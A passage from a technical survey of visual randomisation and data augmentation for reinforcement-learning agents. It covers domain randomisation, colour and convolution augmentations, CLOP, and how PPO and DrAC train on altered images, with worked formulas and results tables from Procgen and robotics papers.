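
The paper's results table lists 55.4 as plain PPO's score on DeepMind Lab, but its introduction lists it as the score of an agent trained with cutout, which covers parts of the image with coloured rectangles. For block lifting, the introduction lists 31.3 for cutout, while plain PPO scored 59.2, so the identical DeepMind Lab scores look like a mistake. The other two scores are not in doubt.

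Training on sixteen versions of the game roughly quadrupled the score, so domain randomisation clearly helped. Random convolution did much better still, and came close to the 352.5 that plain PPO scored in its own training environment. But the comparison is uneven, because random convolution supplies new filters throughout training, while the sixteen versions combined only four wall styles with four floor styles, far less variety than the 1,000 textures that Tobin and colleagues needed. The random-convolution agent also had an extra loss that trained its network to respond similarly to the original and altered images, and it averaged its decisions over ten random filters at test time. The result therefore shows that a handful of themes is not enough, but not that changing the image beats changing the game when both offer the same variety.

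### How wide to make the ranges

More variety can also stop an agent from learning. In CartPole, Slaoui and colleagues found that choosing the background colour at random from an eighth of all possible colours slowed learning, and choosing from half of them also lowered the final performance. In CarRacing, where the agent drives around a track, a PPO agent failed to learn when part of the background could take any colour. Reinforcement learning is at a disadvantage here because an agent that plays badly under every colour scheme gets little reward to learn from. Tobin and colleagues used supervised learning, so their network was given the right answer with every training image.

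*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) attributes some of the poor results to uniform sampling. Its method learns which settings to sample, favouring those where the agent's behaviour differs most from its behaviour in a reference version of the environment.

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) widens the ranges automatically as the agent improves. Each setting's lower and upper limits start out equal, so training begins with a single version. Periodically, the program fixes one setting at one of its limits, draws the rest as usual and records how well the agent does. Once it has enough results for that limit, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, the program moves the limit outwards by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the program moves the limit back in.

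Automatic ranges helped control much more than vision. On a real robot hand that had to turn a block to a series of target positions, a policy trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 2.7 successes in a row, while one trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. That policy received the block's position, not images, so its gain came mostly from randomised physics. A separate network estimated the block's position from camera images, and automatic ranges reduced its error on real images only slightly, from 8.53 to 7.85 mm and from 5.19 to 5.09 degrees.

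Having some visual randomisation mattered far more than tuning it. On the Rubik's cube, a vision network trained without visual randomisation was off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With the full method, the error was 7 degrees in simulation and 8 degrees on real images.

Starting with narrow ranges also saves training time. When OpenAI trained new policies on fixed ranges, those with wider ranges took longer to learn, and a policy whose ranges grew during training learned faster than all of them. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large random changes make learning diverge, and it widens its ranges only after the agent's success rate is high enough. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that no such scheme can vary a setting that the designer left out.

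Many designers still choose broad ranges by hand. The robot policies in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained with 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures, with little tuning of either. Which settings are randomised can matter more than how many. In *VLK* (2026), a simulated humanoid robot walking under changed lighting and camera positions succeeded 41 per cent of the time after training with no visual randomisation, 48 per cent with random camera positions, 87 per cent with random lighting and 90 per cent with both. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) reports that a humanoid opening doors with unseen visuals succeeded 5 to 20 per cent of the time after training on plain grey objects, and 81 to 86 per cent after training with the full range of materials and lighting.

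### Generative models as the renderer

Recent work in robotics uses video-generating models to change a scene's appearance when no engine is available to redraw it. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings of a robot doing a task. One model describes the scene in words and changes a single attribute in that description, such as the colour of a bowl. A video model then redraws the recording to match, guided by the outlines in the original frames. The recorded actions stay the same, but if the instruction mentions a black bowl that is now red, the system rewrites the instruction too.

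On two real robots, policies trained to copy the original recordings never succeeded with recoloured objects. Adding redrawn recordings to the training data raised the success rates to 42.9 and 47.5 per cent. On a standard set of simulated tasks, however, training on redrawn recordings alone gave only 77.0 per cent success, compared with 96.9 per cent for the originals alone and 96.5 per cent for an equal mix.

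*DemoFoundry* (2026) compares a generative renderer with ordinary domain randomisation. A real robot had to move a can to a tray, with 30 attempts for each of three changes in appearance. The policy trained on generated video succeeded 21 times with a green bottle, 22 times with a new background colour and 18 times with new lighting, while the policy trained with simulator randomisation succeeded 5, 10 and 2 times. Both policies had seen these kinds of change in training, so the test gives little evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar kinds.

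This approach would be harder to use in games. Procgen's easy protocol uses 25 million frames, and running each one through a large video model would probably take far more compute than the training itself. Generated frames also don't preserve geometry exactly. Kim and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.80 between the outlines of original and redrawn frames from the main camera, and 0.70 from the robot's wrist camera, compared with 0.96 between neighbouring frames of a recording. A robot may still work if a table edge is slightly displaced, but in a 64 by 64 pixel game a spike is only a few pixels wide, and moving it can change the right action. Generating backgrounds and sprites in advance and letting the engine place them would avoid both problems, but this again requires access to the game.

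## Randomising the image the agent receives

Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, and image augmentation applies a formula to those values. The usual formulas differ in how many versions of a frame they can produce and in what they leave unchanged. Both matter because an agent can keep relying on any cue that stays the same.

Changes that affect the whole picture are a good target for randomisation. For *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built a platform game in which an experimenter can change one visual factor at a time while the rules stay fixed. Their PPO agent often failed when the background or the overall colour and lighting changed, but mostly coped when only the character looked different. A formula applied to the finished image can easily imitate a change in overall colour or lighting, but it can't create a new background.

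In the formulas below, $x_c(i,j)$ is the value of colour channel $c$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $x'$ is the altered image.

### Shuffling the colour channels

Channel shuffling draws a random permutation $\sigma$ of the three channels and applies it to every pixel:

$$x'_c(i,j) = x_{\sigma(c)}(i,j)$$

Suppose a coin is orange-yellow, (255, 200, 0). Swapping the red and blue values turns it sky blue, (0, 200, 255), but doesn't change its position or outline.

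A grey pixel has three equal colour values, so no permutation changes it. If a level has a grey stone background, shuffling recolours the coin and the enemies but leaves the stones unchanged, and the agent can still use them to recognise the level. A red–blue swap also leaves pure green, such as (0, 200, 0), unchanged, although other permutations change it.

Three colour channels can be arranged in only six orders, including the original. *Self-supervised Representation Learning for Reliable Robotic Monitoring of Fruit Anomalies* (2021) describes two ways to produce more variants. Channel splitting copies one randomly chosen channel into all three, which would make the coin white, light grey or black. Choosing each channel's source independently, with repeats allowed, gives $3^3 = 27$ sequences, 26 of which differ from the original.

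Even six orders might break one common shortcut, finding the goal by its colour. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of Procgen's Maze. In their first experiments, agents trained with a yellow line as the goal, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as though they had learned to look for yellow. When the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem, though their training runs differed only in the random seed.

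Part of the explanation is which colour channel an agent relies on. Pure yellow is (255, 255, 0), so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red channel or the green one. A green line looks much like the training goal to an agent that relies on green, but an agent that relies on red can barely detect it and goes for the gem. On a plain black background, agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one. How strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

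Channel shuffling should make this shortcut unreliable. Across the six possible channel orders, pure yellow becomes yellow, magenta or cyan equally often, so any one channel is dark at the goal a third of the time. The agent would have to combine channels or learn the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not train agents on shuffled images, so this is a prediction.

### Permuting a fixed palette

Some games give the agent colour numbers instead of red, green and blue values. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a benchmark of puzzle games shown on a 64 by 64 grid, where each cell has one of 16 colours. *Sensi* (2026), which describes an agent for these games, writes the colours as whole numbers from 0 to 15. A designer can then draw a random permutation $\tau$ of the 16 numbers and relabel every cell:

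$$x'(i,j) = \tau\big(x(i,j)\big)$$

A row of cells numbered 5, 5, 2 might become 11, 11, 0. Shuffling preserves which cells match and which differ, but removes all information about each object's original colour. Grey is shuffled here like any other colour in the palette.

The number of orders is also vastly larger:

$$16! = 20{,}922{,}789{,}888{,}000 \approx 2 \times 10^{13}$$

If an agent trained for 100,000 episodes with a random colour permutation in each, the chance of any permutation repeating would be about 1 in 4,000. With six channel orders, the agent would see each one more than 16,000 times, often enough to learn a separate response to each. Not every game uses all 16 colours, though, so the variety in a single game can be smaller than 16!. A level that uses five colours has $16 \times 15 \times 14 \times 13 \times 12 = 524{,}160$ distinct recolourings, which is still plenty.

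An agent that presses buttons or selects cells can act on a frame with shuffled colours without converting its output, because neither action is expressed in colours. The answer to a static ARC puzzle is a coloured grid, so *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the inverse permutation to the network's answer. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids colour permutations by building the symmetry into the network.

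Palette permutation suits games with flat colours. Procgen's artwork has shading, so a patch of sky contains many slightly different blues. Giving each blue a random new colour would turn the sky into noise and could hide whatever was in front of it.

### Jitter, greyscale, inversion and coloured rectangles

Colour jitter makes random changes to properties such as hue and brightness. It often works in hue–saturation–value space, which describes the same colours with different numbers. If $M$ is the largest of a pixel's three values and $m$ the smallest, then

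$$V = M, \qquad S = \frac{M-m}{M}$$

The value $V$ measures brightness, and the saturation $S$ runs from 0 for grey to 1 for a pure colour. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. When red is the largest value and blue the smallest, as in the coin,

$$H = 60^\circ \times \frac{G-B}{M-m}$$

which gives the coin a hue of 47°. The version of jitter in Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, converts the image to these coordinates, adds random noise to them and converts it back.

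This table compares channel shuffling with several other changes, giving one example of each. The last column lists a property of the image that each change preserves.

| Change | Coin (255, 200, 0) | Grey wall (100, 100, 100) | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red–blue swap | (0, 200, 255) | (100, 100, 100) | Each pixel's three values, in a new order |
| Hue turned by 60° | (55, 255, 0) | (100, 100, 100) | Saturation and value |
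| Brightness halved | (128, 100, 0) | (50, 50, 50) | Hue and saturation |
| Greyscale | (152, 152, 152) | (100, 100, 100) | The average of the three values |
| Inversion | (0, 55, 255) | (155, 155, 155) | The size of every difference between pixels |

Channel shuffling is a special case of changing the hue. It preserves $M$ and $m$, and therefore saturation and value, and it either rotates the colour wheel by a third of a turn or reflects it. Jitter can rotate the wheel by any angle and can also change saturation and value. Changing the hue has no effect on grey, which has no hue.

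Lee and colleagues used a form of jitter that leaves hue alone. It draws separate factors for brightness, contrast and saturation, each between 0.5 and 1.5, and holds them fixed for an episode. In the usual implementation, with factors $b$, $k$ and $s$, the three steps are

$$x' = b\,x, \qquad x' = \bar g + k\,(x - \bar g), \qquad x' = g + s\,(x - g)$$

where $g$ is the pixel's own grey level and $\bar g$ is the average grey level of the whole image. The program cuts off any result below 0 or above 255, which can erase detail. At a brightness of 1.5 the coin becomes (255, 255, 0), and a shading pattern made of bright oranges and yellows would flatten into one colour. The reinforcement-learning library d3rlpy combines jitter in hue–saturation–value space with a contrast change, and its documentation recommends this for real-world images.

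Greyscale replaces all three values with one grey level. Lee and colleagues use the plain average,

$$x'_c = \tfrac{1}{3}(R+G+B)$$

which removes hue and saturation completely. It also merges colours that happen to have the same average. The coin becomes (152, 152, 152), so it would vanish in front of a wall of that grey. Applied to every frame, greyscale adds no variety, and the agent simply plays a grey version of the game. Laskin and colleagues instead convert images with some probability, so the agent gets both versions.

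Inversion replaces each pixel value $x$ with $255 - x$, so bright objects on a dark background become dark objects on a bright one. Lee and colleagues apply it with probability one half. Edges keep their position and strength, but the agent has only two versions of each image to learn from.

Coloured cutout pastes rectangles of random size and colour over the image. If $m(i,j)$ is 1 inside a rectangle and 0 elsewhere, and $k_c$ is the rectangle's colour,

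$$x'_c(i,j) = \big(1-m(i,j)\big)\,x_c(i,j) + m(i,j)\,k_c$$

For cutout, Lee and colleagues draw between zero and five rectangles on the image. In the code that Laskin and colleagues published, each side is between 4 and 24 pixels long, so the largest rectangle would cover 14 per cent of a 64 by 64 image. Cutout doesn't change the colours outside the rectangles. It discourages the agent from relying on any single patch of the screen, such as a distinctive cloud, because that patch is sometimes covered. But a rectangle can also cover a spike, and then the agent has to act without information it needs.

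### Random convolution

A convolution computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of the old pixel and its neighbours. Image-processing networks learn the weights, but random convolution draws them at random and never trains them. With a 3 by 3 filter,

$$x'_c(i,j) = \sum_{c'=1}^{3}\ \sum_{u=-1}^{1}\ \sum_{v=-1}^{1} w_{c,c',u,v}\; x_{c'}(i+u,\, j+v)$$

Each of the three output channels draws on 9 positions in each of the 3 input channels, so there are 81 weights. The same weights apply everywhere in the image.

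The effect on colour is easiest to work out in a flat area, where all nine positions have the same colour. The sums over $u$ and $v$ then reduce to a 3 by 3 matrix that multiplies the pixel's colour. For example, a draw might give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.1\\ 0.8 & -0.4 & 0.1\\ -0.2 & 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}255\\200\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}171\\124\\69\end{pmatrix}$$

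and the coin becomes brown. The same matrix turns the grey wall (100, 100, 100) into (90, 50, 120), a purple. This is a major advantage over channel shuffling and changes of hue, which can't touch a grey background at all.

Where the colour varies, the filter can blur an edge, sharpen it or reverse its contrast, so textures change as well. The filter moves information by at most one pixel, so it preserves the layout. Objects with the same flat colour still match after filtering. A draw can make two different colours nearly the same, because the matrix may shrink the difference between them, but the next draw is unlikely to do this to the same pair.

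Lee and colleagues draw the weights from a Xavier normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}}$$

They chose it to keep the overall variation in the image about the same before and after filtering. Their description counts only channels in $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$, which would give a standard deviation of 0.58. Keeping the variation about the same requires counting all 27 numbers that enter each sum, as the standard definition does, which gives 0.19.

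The full procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a new filter at the start of each training iteration. With probability 0.1, use the clean image instead.
2. Let the agent play with the filtered images. In the CoinRun experiments, 32 copies of the game each ran for 256 steps.
3. Update the network on that batch of play, then go back to the first step.
4. At test time, draw ten filters for every frame, run the policy on each filtered image and average the ten sets of action probabilities.

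One iteration covers 8,192 steps, so a run of 100 million steps uses about 12,200 draws, roughly 11,000 of them random filters. With this many filters, the agent has far less chance to learn each version separately than it does with six channel orders.

Lee and colleagues included clean images because training only on filtered ones can make learning harder. Of the proportions of clean images they tried, 0.1 gave the best score on CoinRun levels with unseen artwork. They averaged over several filters at test time because a single random filter can cause the agent to choose the wrong action. Scores improved with the number of draws and levelled off at around ten. Using ten draws takes about ten times as much computation per decision but requires no extra training.

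Random convolution is less useful when the new background contains different shapes, not just different colours. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020) tested it on simulated control tasks and found that it generalised well to random colours but less well to video backgrounds. Random overlay, which blends the frame with an unrelated photograph, did well on both. The formula in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is

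$$x' = 0.5\,x + 0.5\,y$$

where $y$ is a photograph from a large collection of scenes. Overlay halves the contrast of everything in the game and adds shapes that have nothing to do with it, so the agent has to pick out the game from the clutter. Its drawback is that small or faint objects can get lost. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) uses both methods, choosing one of them at random for each training batch.

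### One draw for all the frames the agent compares

Many agents receive a stack of consecutive frames so that they can detect movement. All the frames in a stack must get the same random change. Laskin and colleagues vary the change from one training example to the next, but keep it the same within each stack.

The reason is easiest to see by subtracting one frame from the next. If $T$ is a channel shuffle or a random convolution, then

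$$T(x_t) - T(x_{t-1}) = T(x_t - x_{t-1})$$

If both frames get the same draw, the difference is still zero wherever nothing has moved. If they get different draws, $T_1$ and $T_2$, a motionless coin contributes $T_1(x) - T_2(x)$, which is generally not zero. Swapping red and blue in only the later frame would make coloured objects across the screen seem to change at once. Separate random crops would be just as bad, since shifting one frame by four pixels looks like four pixels of movement.

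Agents for Procgen usually receive one frame at a time, so there is no stack of frames to keep consistent, but Laskin and colleagues still keep the change consistent over time for PPO. The original CoinRun paints squares into the image whose colours show the agent's velocity. A filter over the whole image presumably recolours these squares too, so the same colour can stand for different speeds under different filters. Lee and colleagues trained successfully anyway, perhaps because the agent can estimate the filter from the rest of the screen or does not need to know its exact speed.

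### Crops, flips and rotations

Spatial changes move pixels without recolouring them. A random crop cuts out a smaller window at a random position:

$$x'_c(i,j) = x_c(i+a,\, j+b)$$

Laskin and colleagues also tested a variant of random cropping that places the whole image at a random position in a larger empty frame. Both methods teach the agent to treat an object the same way when it shifts by a few pixels. Neither changes the colours, so an agent trained with crops alone can still depend entirely on the blue of the sky.

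A flip reverses the image from left to right, and a rotation turns it by a multiple of 90 degrees. Both are riskier because they can change the correct action. In CoinRun the coin is always to the right, so flipping the picture but leaving the recorded action as "right" teaches the agent to run away from the coin. Turning the picture on its side makes gravity appear to pull sideways. A designer could relabel the actions to match a flip, but the agent would be practising for levels that never occur.

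Spatial and colour changes address different weaknesses. In Laskin and colleagues' tests, cropping worked best in BigFish, while colour changes did better on CoinRun levels with unfamiliar artwork.

### Shuffling inside the network

The agent's network turns the image into feature maps, which are small grids that each record where one learned pattern occurs. Early maps respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones can respond to whole objects. Randomisation can act on these maps instead of the image.

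Lee and colleagues tried moving their random filter to later layers. On CoinRun levels with unseen artwork, the score fell as they placed it deeper. Applying it to the shortcut connections that carry information around some layers helped, but not as much as filtering the image.

*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) introduced channel-consistent local permutation (CLOP), which shuffles positions in feature maps and works best on the deepest ones. During training, CLOP visits every position in random order, picks one of that position's direct neighbours, and with probability $\alpha$ swaps the two in all the maps at once. It does nothing at test time.

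"Channel-consistent" means that every map undergoes the same swaps. If one map records "enemy" and another records "moving left" at the same position, both features move to the same new position. Because the swaps are local, most features also stay near where they started. For a 64 by 64 image, the deepest maps of the IMPALA network are 8 by 8, so one swap moves a feature by the equivalent of about 8 pixels.

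CLOP makes small shifts in position and leaves colours unchanged. Bertoin and Rachelson argue that a good action usually remains good after objects move slightly, and that most of the screen is irrelevant. These shifts should therefore stop the agent from memorising exact arrangements of scenery and objects, so CLOP protects against memorising layouts at least as much as against memorising colours.

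The results for depth are probably opposite because a random filter deep in the network blends features that later layers have learned to distinguish, whereas CLOP only changes the features' positions.

Bertoin and Rachelson tested CLOP with PPO on all 16 Procgen games under the easy protocol. These are some of the results:

| Game | PPO: training | PPO: held-out | CLOP: held-out | Change in gap with CLOP |
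|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 18.1 | 4.3 | 19.2 | −44% |
| Dodgeball | 10.8 | 3.3 | 7.2 | −40% |
| StarPilot | 44.7 | 36.1 | 40.9 | −45% |
| Leaper | 7.1 | 6.5 | 9.2 | +17% |
| Heist | 8.8 | 2.7 | 4.5 | −21% |
| CoinRun | 10.0 | 9.0 | 9.1 | −20% |
| Ninja | 9.6 | 6.5 | 5.8 | −29% |
| Plunder | 8.9 | 6.1 | 5.4 | −50% |

CLOP improved results by a very large margin in BigFish and clearly helped in Dodgeball and Leaper. It scored below PPO on held-out levels in Ninja, Plunder and CaveFlyer, where Bertoin and Rachelson suspect the agents needed more training. The generalisation gap shrank by an average of 28 per cent across all 16 games, but this figure is a poor summary. Plunder had the biggest reduction even though its agents got worse on both training and held-out levels, and Leaper's gap widened because its training score rose more than its held-out score.

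Their further tests on BigFish, Dodgeball and Chaser support the two restrictions on swapping. CLOP did worse when it could swap distant positions or when it shuffled each map separately, though both versions still beat plain PPO. It also did worse when placed at earlier layers. The value of $\alpha$ mattered little as long as it was above zero.

### Styles chosen to confuse the agent

All the methods so far choose their changes without checking how the agent responds to them, so many of the altered images may be ones the agent already handles well. In *Style-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Ahn and Park instead train a second network, the generator, to find changes that alter the agent's behaviour.

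Their method relies on a finding from image processing, that the average and spread of each feature map capture much of an image's style, such as its colours and textures. Let $z$ be a set of feature maps, with $\mu(z)$ the average and $\sigma(z)$ the standard deviation of each map. The method removes the old style and puts in a new one:

$$z' = \gamma \cdot \frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} + \beta$$

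Suppose a map has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. A position with the value 100 is then two standard deviations above average. If the new style has $\beta = 150$ and $\gamma = 10$, that position becomes 170, which is still two standard deviations above average. The new style changes the map's overall level and contrast but keeps the pattern of high and low values across the screen.

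There are two ways to choose $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Style mixing takes them from another frame in the same batch, so the new styles always resemble ones from training. The generator can produce styles that no training frame has. It adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the policy's action probabilities differ as much as possible between $z$ and $z'$, while the policy is trained to keep those probabilities the same. Lee, Ahn and Park use both methods in parallel.

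The generator can distort the image too much. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the pattern disappears and no policy could recover the right action. Lee, Ahn and Park acknowledge that this kind of contest can fail when the generator moves in an unhelpful direction, which may happen if the training levels have too few styles.

The paper compares its agent with seven others on eight Procgen games, after 100 million training steps on 200 levels. The agent averaged 35.9 in StarPilot, against PPO's 30.4, and 13.2 in BigFish, against PPO's 10.4. In Dodgeball it scored 3.6, below PPO's 4.1. The paper reports three first places, but its results table shows only two, in StarPilot and BigFish. The agent's average rank was 2.9, hardly better than the 3.1 of a method that selects ordinary augmentations automatically. With three runs per game and standard deviations of 9 to 11 points in StarPilot, even the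 differences that look large may be due to chance.

A breakdown of the method in StarPilot, using smoothed scores, suggests that the generator adds rather little:

| Training in StarPilot | Held-out score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 27.1 ± 0.8 |
| Style mixing alone | 26.8 ± 0.9 |
| Full method without the adversarial loss | 27.4 ± 2.6 |
| Full method | 28.9 ± 4.6 |
| Full method with coloured cutout | 33.7 ± 1.2 |

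Adding the adversarial loss raised the average by 1.5 points, well within the variation between runs. Adding coloured cutout, which needs no second network, raised it by 4.8 points. The full method also took about twice as long to train as PPO.

It did better under heavy visual disturbance. In a simulated walking task with video backgrounds, colour shifts and a moving camera, the agent averaged 139 at the moderate setting, compared with 96 for the algorithm it was built on. But without any disturbance it averaged only 325, while the best competing method reached 930. The scores under disturbance are weak evidence of robustness, because an agent that walks poorly to begin with has little performance to lose.

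A more recent approach uses an image model already trained on many styles. *VIGOR* (2026) describes an earlier method, DG2A, in which the image generator Stable Diffusion produces altered frames guided by saliency maps. This could supply far richer backgrounds than a colour formula, but it depends on the saliency maps marking the right pixels. If an agent already relies on a cloud, its saliency map may mark the cloud as important.

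### Mixing two frames

*Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, by Wang, Kang and colleagues, blends frames from different levels. Their method, mixreg, forms $x' = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2$ with a random weight $\lambda$, and blends the training signals, such as the estimated advantages, in the same proportion. The action comes from whichever frame has the larger weight. Blending only the images brought no improvement in some games, so blending the signals matters. On six Procgen games with 500 training levels, mixreg clearly beat PPO, random cropping, coloured cutout and random convolution. This improvement may not carry over to smaller training sets. Mixreg scored below PPO in nine of the 16 games in the comparison that Bertoin and Rachelson report for 200 easy levels.

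## Training on altered images without disrupting the learning

An image classifier is easy to train on altered pictures because the original labels still apply. A recoloured photograph of a dog, for example, still shows a dog. Reinforcement learning has no such labels. PPO's update for an action such as a jump depends on the probability that the policy gave the jump at the time and on the return that the value function predicted. The network computed both numbers from the clean image, and they may not fit a recoloured one.

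An agent's training data are also less stable than a classifier's. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024) point out in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* that a classifier usually learns from a fixed dataset, whereas an agent collects its own data with a policy that keeps changing. A disruption to learning can therefore get worse, because an agent that has learned badly plays badly and collects less useful data. *DeGuV* (2025) notes that altered images also slow learning.

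The simplest method is to alter only the images. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classifies this as implicit regularisation. Explicit regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective.

### Substituting altered images in PPO

Laskin and colleagues use the simple method, which they call RAD (reinforcement learning with augmented data). The agent plays on unaltered images. For each update, the program draws a small batch of recorded play, alters its images, and runs the learning algorithm unchanged.

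To see what this does to PPO, let $s$ be the clean image, $a$ the action the agent took and $A$ its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data and $\pi_\theta$ the policy being updated. The ratio $\rho$ measures how far the action's probability has moved since the agent took it. Before the first update on a new batch the two policies are identical, so $\rho = 1$ for every action.

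If $f$ is the alteration, substitution replaces the ratio with

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid f(s))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) object in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this ratio need not start at 1, because the policy can respond differently to $f(s)$ and $s$. Some alterations can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

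Suppose the policy gave a jump a probability of 0.5 on the clean image and 0.1 on the recoloured one. The ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, although the network's weights have not changed. With the usual $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. If the jump was a mistake, with an advantage of −1, the unclipped term is −0.2 and the clipped term is −0.8. PPO takes the smaller term, which is constant and so has no gradient. This sample therefore doesn't make the jump less likely, just as if the agent had already unlearned it, even though the agent still jumps half the time on the clean image.

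Clipping suppresses the gradient for only some combinations of ratio and advantage (*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, 2026). The table shows how strongly the update pushes the action's log-probability, relative to a normal first update.

| Probability on clean image | Probability on altered image | Ratio | Push if the action was good | Push if the action was bad |
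|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In the second row, the agent should also learn to jump when it sees the recoloured image, but the update is only a fifth of its normal size. In the third row, the update against a bad action is five times its normal size, because clipping doesn't limit high ratios for bad actions.

Some implementations also use the altered image in the denominator, so the ratio starts at 1. Raileanu and colleagues consider this a mistake too, because the denominator should be the probability the agent gave the action when it chose it. In the example, the agent jumped half the time, but the denominator would imply that it jumped one time in ten.

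They also argue that the agent can only interact with the game through the true images, since rewards are not defined for altered ones. This seems too strict, because the game computes rewards from its own state, whichever picture the network receives. Lee and colleagues let their agent play on filtered images. If the same filter stays in place for the update, the numerator and denominator are computed from the same image and the recorded probabilities are correct. Domain randomisation avoids the problem in the same way, because the game draws the new graphics. However, an agent that plays on altered images may find too little reward to learn from, as with wide colour ranges.

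Raileanu and colleagues also tested substitution with greyscale and with random convolution on held-out levels of Chaser, Miner and StarPilot. Substitution scored far below plain PPO, while their own method, DrAC, used the same alterations and matched or beat plain PPO. Substitution can therefore badly hurt performance, but the ratio may not be the only cause, because DrAC also trains the policy on clean images, which are what the agent sees in the test.

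The damage varies a lot depending on the alteration. Ko and Ok found that substitution with random convolution gave 98 per cent of PPO's training score, averaged over seven games, while substitution with random crops gave 28 per cent, averaged over six. Their crop blacks out everything outside a random rectangle, so it can hide an enemy completely, which probably changes the policy's response far more than recolouring does. In Raileanu and colleagues' tests, substitution beat plain PPO on average across Procgen when it used the best alteration for each game.

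### Penalising a changed response

An alternative is to tell the network directly that the two images mean the same thing. Lee and colleagues did this in 2019 with a feature-matching loss. Let $h(s)$ be the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, from which it computes its outputs. The loss is the average of

$$\lVert h(f(s)) - h(s) \rVert^2$$

and they add it to the PPO loss with a weight of 0.002. Their policy still trains mainly on filtered images, and the extra loss pulls its internal description of a filtered image towards that of the clean one.

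DrAC, short for data-regularized actor-critic, compares the network's outputs instead. It leaves the PPO objective $J_{\text{PPO}}$ entirely on clean images and uses the altered ones only in two penalties:

$$G_\pi = \text{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid f(s))\big], \qquad G_V = \big(V(s) - V(f(s))\big)^2$$

$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - 0.1\,(G_\pi + G_V)$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. For each batch, the program computes the ordinary PPO objective on the clean images, randomly alters each image, runs the network on the altered images and adds the penalties. This takes extra computation because the network processes both versions.

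Take the jump again, and suppose the only other action is to stand still. The clean image gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the altered one 0.1 and 0.9. The policy penalty is

$$G_\pi = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.51$$

and reducing it raises the probability of jumping on the altered image, whether the jump was good or bad. PPO works out separately, from the clean image, whether the agent should jump at all. The penalty also covers every available action, while the PPO objective learns only from the action that the agent took.

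Raileanu and colleagues let the gradient flow only through the response to the altered image, so the response to the clean image acts as a fixed target. This makes training more stable. If the gradient also flowed through the clean response, training could reduce the penalty by making the agent play as badly on the clean image as on the altered one.

Raileanu and colleagues use a weight of 0.1 for both penalties, chosen from six values between 0.0001 and 1. If the value function predicts 6 for the clean image and 4 for the altered one, the value penalty contributes 0.4 to the objective, while the policy penalty in the example contributes only 0.05. The balance between the penalties can matter because the policy and value function share parameters, and the optimiser, Adam, rescales the combined gradient for each parameter. Raileanu and colleagues say one weight is enough because Adam rescales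 the gradient of each term, which is incorrect. Dropping either penalty lowered the average Procgen score, and dropping the policy penalty lowered it more.

### Interference and forgetting

DrAC corrects the objective, but its penalties still change the same weights that PPO is optimising. Ko and Ok call the resulting conflict "interference". To measure it, they trained agents on their single-background Procgen levels with random colours and random crops together. The table shows scores on the training levels, so it measures only the harm to learning.

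| Training method | Heist | Chaser |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no alterations | 9.20 | 5.63 |
| DrAC throughout | 3.53 | 0.16 |
| Distillation throughout | 4.90 | 5.69 |
| Distillation after training | 9.14 | 5.58 |

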